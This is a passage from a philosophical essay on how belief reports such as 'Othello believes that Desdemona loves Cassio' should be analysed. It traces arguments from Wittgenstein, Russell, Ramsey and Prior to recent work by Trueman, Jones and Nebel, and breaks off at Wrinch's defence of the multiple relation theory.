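Wittgenstein put together the *Notes on Logic* in September 1913, three months after the letter that discouraged Russell. In them he kept the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" whole inside the report of Othello's judgment, and tried to say how Othello is related to it. By the time of the *Tractatus*, he had come to think that a belief report does not relate a person to a proposition.

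### The argument for the whole proposition

When we say that A judges something, Wittgenstein wrote, "we have to mention a whole proposition which A judges". He concluded that the proposition itself has to occur in the report. He gave very little argument for this, but we can fill it in from his account of what a proposition is:

1. A report of what Othello judges has to settle what would make him right and what would make him wrong.
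2. The list "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" settles neither, because a list is not the sort of thing that can be so.
3. If we add the form "something has some relation to something", we still haven't settled it, because the same items would fit the judgment that Cassio loves Desdemona.
4. If we put the items in the proper order, we get the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio". This settles it, since Othello is right if she loves Cassio and wrong if she does not.
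5. So the report has to contain this sentence, with the sense it has outside the report.

The last step doesn't follow from the one before it, because something other than the sentence might also work. Wittgenstein's remark that ordinary language "would not contain the whole propositions if it did not need them" is a weak argument, since ordinary language contains much that we could do without. His comparison with "not" is better.

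Suppose Emilia says that Desdemona does not love Cassio. Wittgenstein wrote that however we explain "not", it must make sense to ask what is negated. Emilia is negating the claim that Desdemona loves Cassio. She can't be negating Desdemona, because "not-Desdemona" means nothing, and she can't be negating a list. Changing the notation makes no difference. In his part of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey suggested that we could express negation by writing a sentence upside down, but we would still need a whole sentence to turn over.

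This comparison is awkward for Russell, who held that Othello's believing unites Desdemona, loving and Cassio, so that they need no unity of their own. But there is no believer in "Desdemona does not love Cassio" to unite them. Desdemona might not love Cassio even if nobody had ever considered the matter, so it doesn't help Russell to say that a person who rejects the idea stands in a relation of disbelieving to the same three things. Emilia is also contradicting Othello, so she must be negating what he believes, and if she negates a whole proposition, he believes a whole proposition.

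Russell had once denied that a proposition stays the same when it becomes part of another. In 1903 he wrote that the p in "p implies q" is "not strictly the same" as p by itself, because only p by itself is asserted. Johnston, in *Assertion, Saying and Propositional Complexity in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, points out that this threatens some simple inferences. For example, if Desdemona loves Cassio, and her loving him implies that she has deceived her husband, then she has deceived her husband. This inference is valid only if the same proposition occurs in both premises.

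Wittgenstein replied that in "not-p", p is "exactly the same as if it stands alone", and that assertion is "merely psychological". Johnston explains this by distinguishing asserting that something is so from representing it as so. A diagram might represent that Millie, Fido and Chocky are Jack's pets. If we put a question mark under it, it still represents the same thing, but nobody is asserting it. Similarly, we can use the whole sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" to report Othello's belief without asserting that she loves him.

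### Why a name will not do

Wittgenstein also claimed that we cannot replace "p" with a proper name in "A judges that p". In the published *Notes* this claim comes almost immediately after the remark about the whole proposition, but Russell arranged the text that way. In the typescript of Wittgenstein's summary the two remarks are several pages apart, so it seems best to treat them as separate arguments.

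The point about names is supposed to become clear when we expand the report:

Othello judges that "Desdemona loves Cassio" is true and that "Desdemona does not love Cassio" is false.

In his doctrine of bipolarity, Wittgenstein said that a proposition has two poles, the case in which it is true and the case in which it is false. The expanded report mentions both. To judge that Desdemona loves Cassio is also to rule out that she does not. Someone who would say "yes" to the sentence whatever Desdemona felt has not judged anything about her. A name has no poles, so if we put "Cassio" in place of the sentence, the expanded report would have to mention "not-Cassio", which is nonsense.

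Wittgenstein's objection to having a belief report name a fact instead of a person was that one fact corresponds to both p and not-p, a point Russell later credited to him. In 1913 Wittgenstein called this fact the "meaning" of both propositions, and said that they have the same meaning but opposite senses. If "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Desdemona does not love Cassio" were both names of the fact, we would be reporting the same belief when we said that Othello believed the second before Iago deceived him and the first afterwards.

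We could try to tell these beliefs apart by saying that Othello is related to the same fact in two different ways. Russell later did something like this in *The Analysis of Mind*, where beliefs point towards facts or away from them. Ramsey objected with a case of perception. Suppose a knife is to the right of a book, but I think that it is to the left and that somebody sees it there. I say, "He perceives that the knife is to the left of the book". What I say is false, but it means the same as it would if it were true. So the words after "perceives" can't name a fact, because there is no such fact. Ramsey thought the objection applied to judgment too, and this seems right, because we can understand a report of Othello's belief without knowing what Desdemona feels, and so without knowing which fact there is to name.

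These arguments rule out names of people and names of facts, but not a name for a proposition of the kind Frege believed in, an abstract object that is different for p and for not-p. Wittgenstein denied that the sense of a proposition is a thing, but a follower of Frege would want more argument than the *Notes* provide.

### "Not a relation in the ordinary sense"

According to Wittgenstein, "A judges that p" consists of the name "A", the proposition p with its two poles, and A's being related to both poles "in a certain way". He added that this is "obviously not a relation in the ordinary sense". He wrote the poles as letters on either side of the proposition, a-p-b, and thought a correct notation would connect A with both letters.

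Loving relates Desdemona to Othello, and we can name each of them. The poles of "Desdemona loves Cassio" are the case in which she loves him and the case in which she does not, and we need a sentence rather than a name to specify either. The grammar also shows this difference. "Loves" needs a name on each side, while "believes that" needs a name before it and a sentence after it, a point the logician Arthur Prior later developed.

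Wittgenstein did not explain how Othello is related to the poles. He wrote that once we recognize the structure of the proposition, "the rest is easy", but this underestimated the difficulty.

Wittgenstein's account resembles Russell's theory of 1903, on which Othello is related to one proposition, but the two differ over what a proposition is. Russell's proposition was an entity that one could name, and it would have had Desdemona herself as a part. Wittgenstein's proposition is a sentence in use, and he held that such a sentence is itself a fact, namely that its names stand in a certain order on either side of the verb. This fact, rather than a complex object made out of the names, expresses Desdemona's loving Cassio.

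This lets Wittgenstein explain what holds a false proposition together, which Russell could not do. The names in "Desdemona loves Cassio" are arranged on the page in a certain way whether or not she loves him. That arrangement is a fact, and it makes the sentence a unit, so we don't need a false fact to hold it together.

The arrangement doesn't have to resemble what it expresses. In Wittgenstein's example, an inkpot's being on a table may express that he is sitting in a chair. But then we need a rule for reading one fact as expressing the other.

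### Othello's belief in the *Tractatus*

In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922) Wittgenstein extended this account to thoughts. He wrote that "A believes that p", "A thinks p" and "A says p" all have the form "'p' says p". Such a report correlates two facts by correlating their objects, rather than correlating a fact with an object.

The case of speech is the easiest. Iago utters the words "Desdemona loves Cassio". One name stands for Desdemona and the other for Cassio, and the way the names go together corresponds to loving. So the fact that Iago's words are arranged in this way says that Desdemona loves Cassio. ("Says" here means what Johnston calls representing, and the words would say it even if Iago were asking a question.)

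For belief we have to replace the words with something in Othello. Wittgenstein told Russell in a letter of 1919 that a thought has "psychical constituents that have the same sort of relation to reality as words", though he did not know what these constituents were. Suppose that Othello has one element, d, that stands for Desdemona and another, c, that stands for Cassio, and that a relation S between such elements corresponds to loving. Then

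that d has S to c says that Desdemona loves Cassio.

If Othello believed that Cassio loves Desdemona, c would have S to d, rather than d to c. These are different facts about Othello, so the two beliefs differ, and each corresponds to the right fact in the world. The belief that Desdemona loves Cassio can also be false, because d can have S to c even if she does not love him. Ramsey adopted nearly the same account of order. He held that loving is named by the relation we make between the other two names when we write the sentence, not by the word "loves".

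Wittgenstein also required that it be impossible to judge nonsense, such as the example about penholders. In "'p' says p" the second "p" must be a sentence with a sense, since otherwise we have not said what the first one says. "Desdemona Iagos Cassio" has no sense, so it can't complete the report. This excludes the nonsense, but only because Wittgenstein started from sentences that already make sense.

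Beliefs containing "not" are also easier to handle, since there is now a whole proposition for "not" to apply to. Ramsey thought that a person can feel either disbelief towards the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" or belief towards the same sentence with "not" in it. He took these to be the same attitude because they share many of their causes and effects, although he admitted he could not define these shared properties as precisely as he wished.

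### The threat to truth-functions

Wittgenstein had another reason to be interested in belief. He held that one proposition occurs in another only as the basis of a truth-operation. Most readers take this to mean that the truth of the whole depends only on whether its parts are true. For example, "Desdemona loves Cassio or Iago is lying" is true because Iago is lying. If we replace "Desdemona loves Cassio" with another falsehood, such as "Desdemona loves Roderigo", the whole remains true.

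Belief reports do not work like this. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio but does not believe that she loves Roderigo, though both claims are false. So the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" does not really occur in the report, or Wittgenstein's thesis is wrong, or the thesis means something else.

Schang, in *Wittgenstein's Attitudes*, quotes David Favrholdt, who defends the thesis by claiming that "'p' says p" means nothing more than p. This can't be right as an account of belief reports. The report of Othello's belief would then mean only that Desdemona loves Cassio, and would be false even though Othello does believe it.

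Schang also describes a reply that Russell gave in 1923. Russell thought that the proposition occurs in a belief report as a form of words, and that the report is about those words. He therefore accepted that belief reports are an exception. His idea does not save the thesis, even if a sentence in quotation marks is only a name for some words and no proposition occurs there, because Wittgenstein's formula also contains the sentence without quotation marks. "'Desdemona loves Cassio' says that Desdemona loves Cassio" is true. Changing only the second occurrence gives "'Desdemona loves Cassio' says that Desdemona loves Roderigo", which is false. The formula has the same problem as the belief report it was meant to explain.

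Lokhorst (1988), in *Ontology, Semantics, and Philosophy of Mind in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, offers a more promising defence. He thinks the usual reading of the thesis is mistaken. On his reading, Wittgenstein meant that a sentence inside another always occurs as a sentence and never as a name, which is what the *Notes* had argued for belief. Lokhorst then separates two ideas that people often confuse. The first is that we can replace any sentence inside another with one of the same truth value without changing the truth value of the whole. Belief reports fail this test. The second is that the truth values of all the elementary sentences, which describe the simplest facts, together determine the truth value of every sentence. Belief reports can pass this test, because fixing all the elementary facts, including how the elements of Othello's thoughts are arranged, also fixes what he believes.

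This makes the *Tractatus* consistent on the point, but Lokhorst has to make substantial repairs. He says we must fill a gap in the text from the *Notes*, and he calls the comparison with "'p' says p" "most unfortunate". By the standards of the *Tractatus*, a sentence about what another sentence says is nonsense, while "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" is ordinary English. Lokhorst therefore takes the formula to give the report's truth conditions, not a translation of it.

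### What has happened to the believer?

"'Desdemona loves Cassio' says that Desdemona loves Cassio" does not mention Othello. It would be true if he had never heard of Cassio.

Lokhorst restores Othello to the analysis by treating "Othello" as shorthand for a large class of facts, some of which are thoughts. The report is true if at least one of these facts says that Desdemona loves Cassio. Only this last part, which Lokhorst calls the "business part", following Elizabeth Anscombe, resembles "'p' says p". This seems a sensible reading of Wittgenstein, who wrote only that the reports are "of the form" he gives.

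Wittgenstein's account still doesn't distinguish believing from other things Othello might do with the same thought. He could wonder whether Desdemona loves Cassio, or imagine it, or dismiss it, and each time something in him would represent her as loving Cassio. Wittgenstein treated believing, thinking and saying alike, and presumably didn't mind this gap, since he regarded assertion as a matter for psychology. But an account of what belief is has to distinguish it from these other attitudes. Ramsey added a feeling of belief, and then said that the importance of beliefs lies not in their "intrinsic nature" but in their causes and, above all, their effects. That seems the right place to look for the difference, since Othello would not have killed Desdemona if he had only been wondering whether she loved Cassio.

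Wittgenstein argued that whatever represents a fact has to have parts, as a sentence does, so a simple soul could not represent Desdemona as loving Cassio. He concluded that there is no such thing as the soul "as it is conceived in contemporary superficial psychology", and added that "a composite soul would not be a soul any longer".

Lokhorst (1991), in *Wittgenstein on the Structure of the Soul*, counts at least four conflicting interpretations of this remark. Many readers think that Wittgenstein took the mind to be a bundle of thoughts, and in notes he dictated to Moore in 1914 he did say that he, like the sentence "p", could not be something simple. Lokhorst thinks that Wittgenstein then changed his mind, probably after reading Schopenhauer, and that in the *Tractatus* the soul is simple but does not represent anything. He thinks such a soul would be useless and that Wittgenstein should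 have kept the bundle view. Who is right about the history does not matter much for the analysis of belief, because on either reading the thing in Othello that represents Desdemona's loving Cassio is a complex fact, not a simple self.

### What makes an inner fact say that p?

The analysis assumes that d stands for Desdemona. If d is only an event in Othello's head, we need to know what connects it with her rather than with Emilia. According to the *Tractatus*, we use written marks to express a possible state of affairs by thinking the sense of the proposition. Thoughts can't get their sense in the same way, because each thought would need another to give it sense, and so on without end.

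Some commentators, including Anthony Kenny according to Lokhorst, think that the elements of a thought get their meanings from the metaphysical subject, a self that Wittgenstein says is not part of the world but its limit. Lokhorst cannot understand how a self outside the world could attach meanings to things inside it. Such a self would also need parts to tell one fact from another. He points out that for Wittgenstein the relation that makes something a picture already "belongs to the picture", so thoughts have their meanings from the start. Wittgenstein probably believed this, but it explains why d stands for Desdemona only by saying that d is the kind of thing that stands for her.

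Ramsey said openly that he was leaving aside the question of how names mean objects. He thought that a logician can take it for granted that they do, just as a student of chess doesn't need to know what atoms the chessmen are made of. But he did suggest how to treat beliefs that do not involve words. If we say that a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, we might mean only that it avoids such caterpillars after some unpleasant experiences. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour counts as the belief because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. His suggestion is harder to apply to Othello, since killing his wife would have done him no good even if she had loved Cassio. Ramsey applied it only to beliefs like the chicken's.

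To report what the chicken believes, we need the whole sentence "These caterpillars are poisonous", because we have to say when its behaviour would be useful, and a list of caterpillars and poisonousness would not tell us that. Wittgenstein's argument in the *Notes* therefore supports the claim about reports even in this case, but not the claim about objects, since we can use the sentence without supposing that the chicken is related to an entity called a proposition. Ramsey agreed with Russell that a judgment has many objects, not one. He only thought that Russell should have explained the multiple relation, perhaps by building it up from relations between parts of the believer's thought and the separate objects.

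The *Tractatus* assumes that Othello's thought has parts that match the parts of the sentence. This assumption about inner states comes from Wittgenstein's theory of how facts represent other facts, not from his argument that a report must contain a whole proposition. That argument does not require the chicken to have one element that stands for caterpillars and another that stands for poison.

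## Can the whole proposition be brought in by naming it?

Wittgenstein's argument in 1913 that no name can replace the sentence after "Othello judges that" did not deal with names of abstract propositions. Most philosophers now think that belief reports contain names of exactly this kind. On their analysis, "believes" goes between two names, as "loves" does, and the words "that Desdemona loves Cassio" name a proposition:

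[Othello] believes [that Desdemona loves Cassio].

The report contains the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio", but only as part of a longer name, much as "Desdemona" is part of "Desdemona's handkerchief".

We can call this the naming view. It combines three claims: verbs like "believes" stand for relations, "that"-clauses are names, and these names refer to propositions. *Propositional Attitude Predicates and 'That'-Clauses* quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who calls it "the default theory that must be defeated if it's not to be accepted".

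### Arguments for the naming view

Some English sentences seem to use a "that"-clause as a name. "That Desdemona loves Cassio is what Othello believes" looks like an identity statement, similar to "Cassio is the man Othello dismissed".

The best-known argument for the naming view comes from inferences such as this one:

Othello believes everything Iago says.

Iago says that Desdemona loves Cassio.

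So Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio.

This is clearly valid, and the naming view makes it as simple as an inference from "Othello trusts everyone Iago trusts". The premise about everything Iago says becomes

For every x, if Iago says x, then Othello believes x,

and we put the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio in place of x. Similarly, if Othello and Roderigo both believe that Desdemona loves Cassio, there is something they both believe, namely the proposition.

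There also seem to be truths that nobody has ever entertained. A beach in Cyprus had an exact number of grains of sand on the day Othello landed, and probably nobody will ever consider the truth about what that number was. Russell had to deny that such truths exist. *The Multiple Relation Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the same difficulty for Friederike Moltmann's modern version of Russell's theory. It adds that if propositions depend on what people think, two of them might exist without the proposition that joins them with "and". If propositions are abstract objects, they can exist without anybody thinking of them.

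### What a name leaves out

If propositions are objects, we can give them any names we like. Jones (2019), in *Propositions and Cognitive Relations*, calls one "Tom". Let Tom be the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio. Then "Othello believes Tom" should be a complete and true report of Othello's belief. But someone who hears it cannot tell whether the belief is about Desdemona or the Turkish fleet.

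Ludwig (2020) says in *Propositions and higher-order attitude attributions* that philosophers often object to theories on which belief reports are about sentences. Their objection is that we cannot know that someone believes that p without knowing what he believes. Ludwig argues that the naming view faces a parallel problem.

A defender can reply that "Tom" is merely an unhelpful name. English does allow reports that name a proposition without stating it. "Euler believed Goldbach's conjecture" is a good report, although many people who hear it won't know the conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. "That Desdemona loves Cassio" is a more helpful name than "Tom", because anyone who understands it can work out which proposition it names. But they do so by understanding the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio". So even if a name is enough to make a report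 true, we still need a sentence to learn what Othello believes.

Jones also objects that the naming view must explain what Tom has to do with whether Desdemona loves Cassio. The obvious answer is that Tom represents that Desdemona loves Cassio. But being closely acquainted with something that represents a fact doesn't always make us aware of the fact. Someone can study a map of Helvellyn, a mountain in the English Lake District, without learning that there is a survey pillar on its summit, if she doesn't know that blue triangles stand for survey pillars. If she does know this, she already knows that something is so, which is the kind of knowledge the naming view was supposed to explain. Jones thinks that explaining Othello's belief by his relation to Tom is circular in the same way.

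The defender can say that believing a proposition is unlike looking at a map. Perhaps anyone who has this relation to Tom takes it that Desdemona loves Cassio, without having to interpret Tom first. Jones admits he hasn't ruled this out, but considers it a last resort because it leaves the connection unexplained. That seems fair, though every theory of belief leaves something unexplained. The defender's difficulty is that she has two basic facts, Othello's relation to Tom and Tom's representing that Desdemona loves Cassio, where one might be enough.

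### Trueman's argument

Trueman (2018), in *The Prenective View of Propositional Content*, argues that Wittgenstein's objection to Russell defeats an attractive version of the naming view. He begins with the view in its most general form, which holds that propositions are objects. On this view, anything that says or represents that something is so, including beliefs, sentences and assertions, does this by being related to a proposition.

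Propositions are true or false, so they too must represent something as being so. On the general view, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio would have to do this by being related to a proposition, presumably itself. But it can't represent anything about Desdemona just by being related to itself, any more than Iago could be somebody's brother just by being related to himself. The defender therefore needs a different account of how propositions represent things.

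Many philosophers think that propositions have a structure. On this version of the naming view, a proposition says what it does because of the constituents from which somebody could build it up. If a is the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, and R is whatever relation a proposition has to its constituents, we can write

R(a, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

(Trueman's own examples are about other people, but nothing depends on this.) The formula is Russell's analysis of judgment with a proposition in the place of Othello, and it invites the same substitution:

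R(a, Desdemona, Iago, Cassio).

Now a would be the proposition that Desdemona Iagos Cassio, and there is no such proposition.

The defender will want to exclude Iago with a rule, and Trueman considers a rule about things, that R can hold only if the third item is a relation. Since Iago is not a relation, this rule makes the new formula false, but Trueman thinks it has to be nonsense. When we report what a proposition says, we describe how the world would be if the proposition were true, so we must be able to read this off the report. Some reports are indirect, such as "Othello believes everything Iago says", but Trueman thinks we can also report directly anything we can report indirectly. When we try to read what a says off the formula about Iago, we get only "Desdemona Iagos Cassio", which is not a way the world could be. So the formula does not report anything, even falsely. The rule about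 things can't make the formula nonsense, because we can apply the rule to Iago only if the formula already makes sense.

Trueman therefore thinks that the defender needs a rule about words. It would allow only a verb in the third place, and "Iago" is not a verb, so the new formula would be ungrammatical. But then "loving" must also be working as a verb in the original formula. The verb "loves" needs one name before it and another after it, and the only sensible way to supply them here is with "Desdemona" and "Cassio". So the original formula should really be

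R(a, Desdemona loves Cassio).

It now has two parts, a name and a complete sentence, and the sentence does not name anything.

The defender could avoid constituents and say that a proposition has its content because of the conditions in which it is true:

Necessarily, a is true if and only if Desdemona loves Cassio.

Wittgenstein's objection does not apply to this. But it again has a name on one side and a complete sentence on the other. Trueman then asks why we should not describe Othello's belief in the same way, using the sentence directly. If a proposition can have its content without being related to a further proposition, it seems Othello's belief can too, which would make the proposition an unnecessary intermediary.

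### Which step should a defender deny?

Some defenders might deny that propositions say anything, on the grounds that propositions are what people say and believe and have no contents of their own. Trueman replies that the naming view requires propositions to be true or false, and that nothing can be true or false without in some sense saying something. This reply seems correct if propositions are objects.

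It is more promising to deny that the formula about Iago must be nonsense. Suppose that propositions are ordered sequences of their constituents. Then the formula means that a is the sequence of Desdemona, Iago and Cassio, which is intelligible. Trueman agrees that it is intelligible, and concludes that propositions cannot be sequences. But the defender can instead conclude that Trueman's requirement is too strong. The formula is part of an explanation of how a proposition comes to say something, and we needn't be able to read what a proposition says off every sentence of that kind. "No proposition has just Desdemona, Iago and Cassio as its constituents" seems to be true, and it would be odd if a theory of propositions prevented us from stating it.

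If this reply works, the naming view is not refuted. But its defender must still say, as Russell had to, which combinations of constituents to allow, without relying on the idea of something that could be so.

Trueman's last step is also open to question. A defender of propositions might agree that we need a sentence to state what a proposition says, but still keep propositions to explain inferences like the one about everything Iago says. Trueman points out that the same inferences arise for propositions themselves. For example, two propositions are identical if and only if they say the same thing. If the defender can understand "the same thing" here without a further layer of propositions, she should be able to understand it when Othello and Roderigo believe the same thing. Whether she needs propositions therefore depends on how well we can generalize about what people believe without naming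 propositions.

### The sentence in use

Prior, in his posthumous book *Objects of Thought* (1971), divided the report differently:

[Othello] believes that [Desdemona loves Cassio].

In "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio," the expression "believes that" joins a name on the left to a sentence on the right. Philosophers call such an expression a prenective, because it behaves like a predicate at one end and like a connective such as "and" at the other. A person who makes this report uses the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" and does not name a proposition.

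Prior's division has a grammatical problem. In *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, Trueman (2020) says he had not taken it seriously enough. When we reorder the report as "That Desdemona loves Cassio is what Othello believes", the word "that" moves with the sentence instead of staying with "believes", so linguists treat "that Desdemona loves Cassio" as a unit. Trueman now accepts this, but he argues that the unit functions as a sentence. On his revised view, "that" only marks the sentence as part of a longer one and adds nothing to its meaning, which is why we can leave it out of "Othello believes Desdemona loves Cassio".

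Linguists often assign a "that"-clause an object as its semantic value, which represents how the clause contributes to the truth of longer sentences. This doesn't show that the clause names the object. As Trueman points out, linguists often assign the same objects to ordinary sentences without concluding that those sentences are names.

On this analysis we generalize about beliefs with a variable that stands where a sentence would. From "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" we can infer

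For some p, Othello believes that p.

The variable p takes the place of "Desdemona loves Cassio", as x takes the place of "Cassio" when we infer "For some x, Othello dismissed x". The premise about Iago becomes

For every p, if Iago says that p, then Othello believes that p.

If we put "Desdemona loves Cassio" for p, the inference goes through as easily as on the naming view.

We can also say that Othello has a true belief:

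For some p, Othello believes that p, and p.

This is grammatical because p can stand alone, as a sentence can. "For some x, Othello believes x, and x" is not grammatical, so on the naming view we have to end with "and x is true". We can also say that some truths are never entertained, by saying that for some p, p, and nobody ever entertains the thought that p. So Prior's analysis can handle the main arguments for the naming view, provided we can make sense of these variables.

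Trueman's view also offers an answer to Russell's problem of false belief. Trueman says that Othello's belief relates him to a way for the world to be, and that the world is not that way. This would bring back Russell's false objects if ways for the world to be were objects, but Trueman denies that they are. He says we express them with sentences and cannot name them. He lists false belief among the questions his view has yet to answer fully. A critic may suspect that the grammar only blocks the question of how Othello can be related to a love that doesn't exist. But she would need to show that the question makes sense without assuming that what follows "believes that" is a name.

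### The substitution problem

If "that Desdemona loves Cassio" names a proposition, we should be able to replace it with another name of the same proposition, such as "the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio". The replacement works after "believes" but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it fails after "holds". Othello may hold that Desdemona loves Cassio, but it does not follow that he holds the proposition that she does.

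Nebel (2019), in *Hopes, Fears, and Other Grammatical Scarecrows*, discusses two other examples. Prior noticed that someone can fear that a thing is so without fearing the proposition that it is so. Othello fears that Desdemona loves Cassio, but he isn't afraid of propositions. The philosopher Bede Rundle noticed that inserting "the proposition" after "hopes" isn't even grammatical. Roderigo hopes that Desdemona will leave Othello, but we can't say that he "hopes the proposition" that she will.

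On Prior's analysis, the "that"-clause is not a name, so there is no reason to expect these replacements to work. Nebel defends the naming view by arguing that English leaves a preposition unspoken. "Othello is afraid that Desdemona loves Cassio" means that he is afraid *of* something, but English does not allow "of" before "that". The preposition reappears in "That Desdemona loves Cassio, which Othello was afraid of, was not true", and Norwegian keeps it in front of the "that"-clause. Nebel thinks the full verb in Rundle's example is likewise "hopes for", so we should compare "Roderigo hopes that" with "Roderigo hopes for the proposition that".

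This makes the sentence grammatical, but hoping for a proposition is still different from hoping that it is true. Nebel therefore suggests that in such sentences the words "the proposition that Desdemona will leave Othello" do not refer to a proposition. This is surprising from a defender of the naming view, since we would expect those words, if any, to name a proposition. Still, his evidence about prepositions is good, and it shows that a failed replacement does not by itself prove that a "that"-clause isn't a name. Similarly, "I am writing" becomes ungrammatical if we simply replace "I" with "Jake", even if Jake is the speaker.

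Prior's analysis has trouble with sentences where a that-clause can be replaced by what looks like a name. In "Othello believes the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio", such a phrase follows "believes". Trueman could treat this sentence as a long-winded way of saying that Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. "Euler believed Goldbach's conjecture" is a little harder, but we could read it roughly as "For some p, Goldbach conjectured that p, and Euler believed that p".

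A harder example uses "something". Suppose we know that either "Iago is annoying Othello" or "That the handkerchief is missing is annoying Othello" is true, but we don't know which. We can still say "Something is annoying Othello". If "something" generalizes about objects in one case and stands in for a sentence in the other, no single reading of our remark follows from both. Trueman discusses a similar example from Thomas Hofweber and accepts that it is an important objection. He replies that it applies to anyone who rejects the naming view, because "is annoying Othello" then needs two readings as well. This shows that Hofweber is no better off, but a defender of the naming view can still count the example in her favour.

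### Does "for some p" need propositions?

The American logician W. V. Quine held that only variables in the position of names can express genuine generality. On his view, if we say "For some p, Othello believes that p", we must explain what objects p ranges over. The natural candidates are propositions, and if we accept them, we return to the kind of ontology that Prior's analysis was supposed to avoid.

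Hofweber, who also denies that "that"-clauses name anything, reads such statements as very long disjunctions. "There is something that Othello and Roderigo both believe" would mean that both believe that grass is green, or both believe that Desdemona loves Cassio, and so on through every sentence of English. This requires no propositions, but it seems to give the wrong result for "Some fact cannot be expressed in present-day English". The disjunction would consist entirely of false claims, such as "Present-day English cannot express that grass is green". Hofweber accepts that English can express every fact. Trueman finds this implausible, because no language of a thousand years ago could express quantum mechanics, and physicists a thousand years from now will probably say things that we can't.

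Trueman and Jones work in higher-order metaphysics, which uses variables in the positions of predicates and sentences as well as names. They hold that we can understand "for some p" without translating it into talk about objects. We use names to refer to objects, so "for some x" generalizes about objects. We use sentences to say how things are, so "for some p" generalizes about how things are. Trueman adapts a suggestion of Prior's for putting this into English, which in our example gives "Othello believes that things are somehow, and Roderigo believes that they are thus too".

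Jones also argues that defenders of the naming view need such variables themselves. Their theory is meant to cover every belief:

For every p, to believe that p is to stand in the believing relation to the proposition that p.

Here p stands in the position of a sentence. A defender could instead give a pattern and say that every English sentence of that pattern is true, but she would then have many claims about particular beliefs rather than a single claim about belief that somebody could deny. The pattern would also leave out beliefs that no English sentence expresses. This is a strong reply to a defender who calls sentence variables unintelligible, but a defender who accepts them can still believe in propositions for other reasons.

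It seems unfair to demand a definition of "for some p" in other terms, since we can't define "for some x" without using "some" or an equivalent expression either. But people who explain sentence variables keep using nouns, such as "ways for the world to be", which look like names of objects. Trueman admits that some of his own statements about contents may strictly be nonsense, though he hopes they are helpful nonsense.

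Even if English can generalize only about objects, the argument from "everything Iago says" may not show that Othello is related to propositions. Jones suggests that objects could serve as stand-ins, one for each thing a sentence can express. We could then use "everything" to talk about the stand-ins, and so indirectly convey what Iago says and Othello believes. Any objects would do if there were enough of them and we matched them correctly to what sentences express, so it would be a mistake to ask which ones Othello really believes.

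### From reports to objects

Someone who thinks that we must use a complete sentence to report what Othello believes can therefore accept either analysis. On the naming view, we need the sentence to know which proposition the "that"-clause names. On Prior's analysis, we need it because nothing else can fill the place after "believes that". The claim about reports does not imply the claim about objects, since Prior's analysis is coherent and satisfies the first without the second. It doesn't refute the claim about objects either, because a proposition might exist and be what Othello believes even if we can identify it only by using a sentence.

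Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "entity". Jones still says that believing relates Othello to a proposition, but by "proposition" he means what the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" expresses, and he denies that this is an object. He accepts that it is an entity if an entity is anything we can generalize about, but not if an entity must be something we could name.

Prior's analysis also leaves open what believing is. Jones mentions the theory that to believe that p is to plan and act as if p, which already has a sentence where Prior's analysis needs one. Trueman allows that Othello's brain may have to represent Desdemona as loving Cassio if he is to believe that she does, but denies that his belief is a relation to this representation.

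## Can a relation to constituents be made to work after all?

Philosophers who think a belief report names a proposition and those who follow Prior both put a complete sentence after "Othello believes". Russell had hoped to put only a list of objects there. He kept looking for a way to do this until 1918, and some philosophers think he gave up too early.

### Two verbs

In his 1918 lectures, Russell asked what kind of fact it is when somebody has a belief at a particular moment. He still held that there is no single thing that a person believes. He couldn't accept that "curious shadowy things" such as "That today is Wednesday" exist when it is Tuesday. He thought a complete description of the world would mention false beliefs but not false propositions by themselves.

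However, Russell no longer thought we could treat loving as one more object alongside Desdemona and Cassio, as he had in 1912. He now said that the fact that Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio contains two verbs, and that both have to occur as verbs. (He used "verb" for both the word and what it stands for.) We also can't split this fact into Othello's believing and Desdemona's loving Cassio, because she doesn't love him.

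Russell tried to draw a diagram of Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. An arrow for believing runs down from Othello, and below it an arrow for loving runs from Desdemona to Cassio. The diagram is wrong because the second arrow joins the two names even though Desdemona does not love Cassio. Russell concluded that nothing in space has the same form as a belief. He called belief "a new beast for our Zoo", the zoo being his inventory of the forms facts can have, and credited Wittgenstein with discovering it.

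This states the problem clearly but doesn't solve it. Loving has to occur in Othello's belief as a verb, without relating anything, and Russell did not explain how it could. He had also begun to doubt whether there are any facts of this kind. On the behaviourist view, a man's belief that there is a train at 10:25 consists just in his setting off for the station in time, and running if he gets there at 10:24. Russell did not think the view was right, but admitted it was difficult to refute.

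Russell abandoned the multiple relation theory in *On Propositions* in July 1919. The theory requires a mind, or subject, as one of the things that believing relates, and he now held that the subject is "not empirically discoverable" (quoted in van der Schaar). Historians disagree about whether this was his only reason. He now took propositions to be complexes of words or images in the believer's mind, and believing to be a feeling.

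Suppose Othello pictures Desdemona kissing Cassio's hand. The picture exists even if she has never done so, and it differs from a picture of Cassio kissing hers, so the new theory can explain false belief and the order of the constituents with little trouble. But Othello now has something before his mind that is true or false as a whole, which Russell had denied since 1910. Images also work poorly for beliefs containing "not" and "if". It is hard to picture Desdemona not kissing Cassio's hand without just picturing her doing something else. Words express such beliefs better, but only if Othello combines them into a sentence.

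### Wrinch's extension

In the same month, the journal *Mind* published a defence of the theory Russell was giving up, written by Dorothy Wrinch, who had studied logic with him. Felappi (2021) explains in *It is quite conceivable that judgment is a very complicated phenomenon* that Wrinch mainly wanted to extend the theory to compound and general judgments, which Russell had planned to treat in the part of his 1913 book that he never wrote.

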